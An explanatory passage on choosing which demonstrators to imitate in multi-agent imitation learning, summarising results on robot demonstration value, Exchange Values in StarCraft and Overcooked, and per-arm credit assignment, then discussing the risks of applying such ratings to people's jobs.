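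The best rating cutoff for choosing whom to imitate depends on how much harm the weaker recordings do. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this for robots that learn from human operators in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. In their main task, a simulated robot had to put a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds. About 62 recordings by inexperienced operators were as useful as 40 by experienced ones.

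If a developer already has 40 recordings from each group, a strict bar keeps only the 40 from experienced operators. A loose bar keeps all 80, which are as useful as about 58 from experienced operators, so it is the better choice. However, a training set with equal numbers from both groups needed 13% more recordings than the groups' separate values implied.

Mixing recordings from both groups could do worse than using only the weaker group's. With 100 recordings and a limit of 100 seconds, robots trained on experienced operators succeeded 57% of the time, those trained on inexperienced operators 52%, and those trained on half of each 47%. Guo and colleagues also found that combining two experienced operators worked less well than training on one of them, with 40 recordings in each case, possibly because operators do the task in different ways and a system that learns from several may switch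 between them. The study covered two simulated tasks and four operators, so the exact figures probably won't apply elsewhere.

The inexperienced operators' main fault was slowness, so their recordings were still useful. But adding more recordings of a cook who blocks the counter would make the system worse. A developer can train imitators with two or three different minimum ratings for demonstrators and compare how well teams of copies of each one do. The best result will also be partly luck, so the chosen imitator needs a fresh set of test runs.

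### What the imitation experiments found

Franzmeyer and colleagues set the threshold in each game according to how much data they had. The next table shows their scores and the selected individuals' lead over the high-scoring episodes, with a standard error calculated from the spread over five runs.

| Test | Everyone | Good teams | Good individuals | Lead over good teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
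| StarCraft 2s3z | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 | +2.0 ± 1.3 |
| Cramped Room, human players | 153 | 163 | 171 | +7.6 ± 4.1 |
| Coordination Ring, human players | 105 | 102 | 115 | +12.7 ± 3.6 |
| Coordination Ring, cooks of every quality | 15.4 | 24.0 | 30.2 | +6.2 ± 3.7 |
| Coordination Ring, a quarter obstructive | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 | −2.2 ± 1.6 |

Selecting individuals clearly beat imitating everyone in the first four tests, though by less in the second and third. The evidence that it beats selecting good teams is weaker, since only one of its leads over that method is more than two standard errors. The results could also vary more between collections of teams than between training runs.

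The researchers tried a fourth method, offline reinforcement learning, which uses the recordings to learn which actions lead to high scores. With only one score at the end of each recording, it failed badly. In Cramped Room it scored 12.5 with the human recordings, less than a tenth of plain imitation's score.

Most of the demonstrators were programs. The StarCraft agents came from different stages of training, so they probably differed in skill more than a company's staff would. The 100 teams were a random sample of about a billion possible ones. Only some of the Overcooked recordings came from people, who were anonymous and could be rated only in groups. The experiments therefore support the general idea, but the researchers did not rate identified people from their team scores and then imitate the best.

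Later work has begun to judge single actions. To credit each robot arm separately, Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the final result from the situation alone, then with the first arm's action added, and then with the second's added too. An arm's credit is the change in the prediction when its action is added. Training on the actions with positive credit raised the success rate by 8.1 percentage points on average over eight simulated tasks, and by 34 points on three tasks with real robots.

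Some of that gain came from new recordings rather than from the credit. On four hard tasks, success rose from 42.8% to 50.3% without extra human demonstrations and to 56.0% with them. No experiment trained on whole successful recordings, so the results don't show how much the separate credits add. The credits also depend on the order of the arms, because the model scores the first arm without using the second arm's action. EV2BC remains the closest tested method for a developer who has only team scores and lists of members.

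### Using ratings on people

Franzmeyer and colleagues warn that Exchange Values can be misused in any larger system that judges the people they describe, and note that discrimination based on protected attributes is generally unlawful. The warning is well founded, because a mistake that loses the developer a little data when choosing recordings for training can take away someone's livelihood when deciding pay or dismissal.

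Such mistakes would be common. If a manager dismissed the bottom tenth of the 200 demonstrators in the earlier table, ten or eleven of those 20 people would not truly belong there, and one would be better than average. Some people would also be misjudged more often than others, since a person who takes on hard tasks or has one weak partner can get a low rating again and again. Gu and Koenker also think league tables can be a harmful influence on policy, even though people love to make them.

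A developer should therefore decide in advance what the ratings are for and keep them away from managers who might use them for something else. The developer should also check whether the excluded people have something in common, such as a night shift, a disability or a first language. If they do, the ratings may reflect their working conditions, and the trained system may never learn from people like them.

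People should know that their work is being rated, whether a system will learn from their recordings, and what else could depend on the result. They should also see the rating with its baseline, its uncertainty and the number of episodes behind it. The newcomer, for example, could be told: "Your teams did well in your four sessions. Our best estimate is that you add two points compared with an average colleague, but anything from −3 to +7 is plausible." Someone who nearly always works with the same partner should be told that their individual contributions can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

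They should also be able to correct the record. A cook may know that the stove was broken that evening, or that the list of team members is wrong. Corrections matter to colleagues too, because changing one person's episodes changes the ratings of everyone who worked with them.
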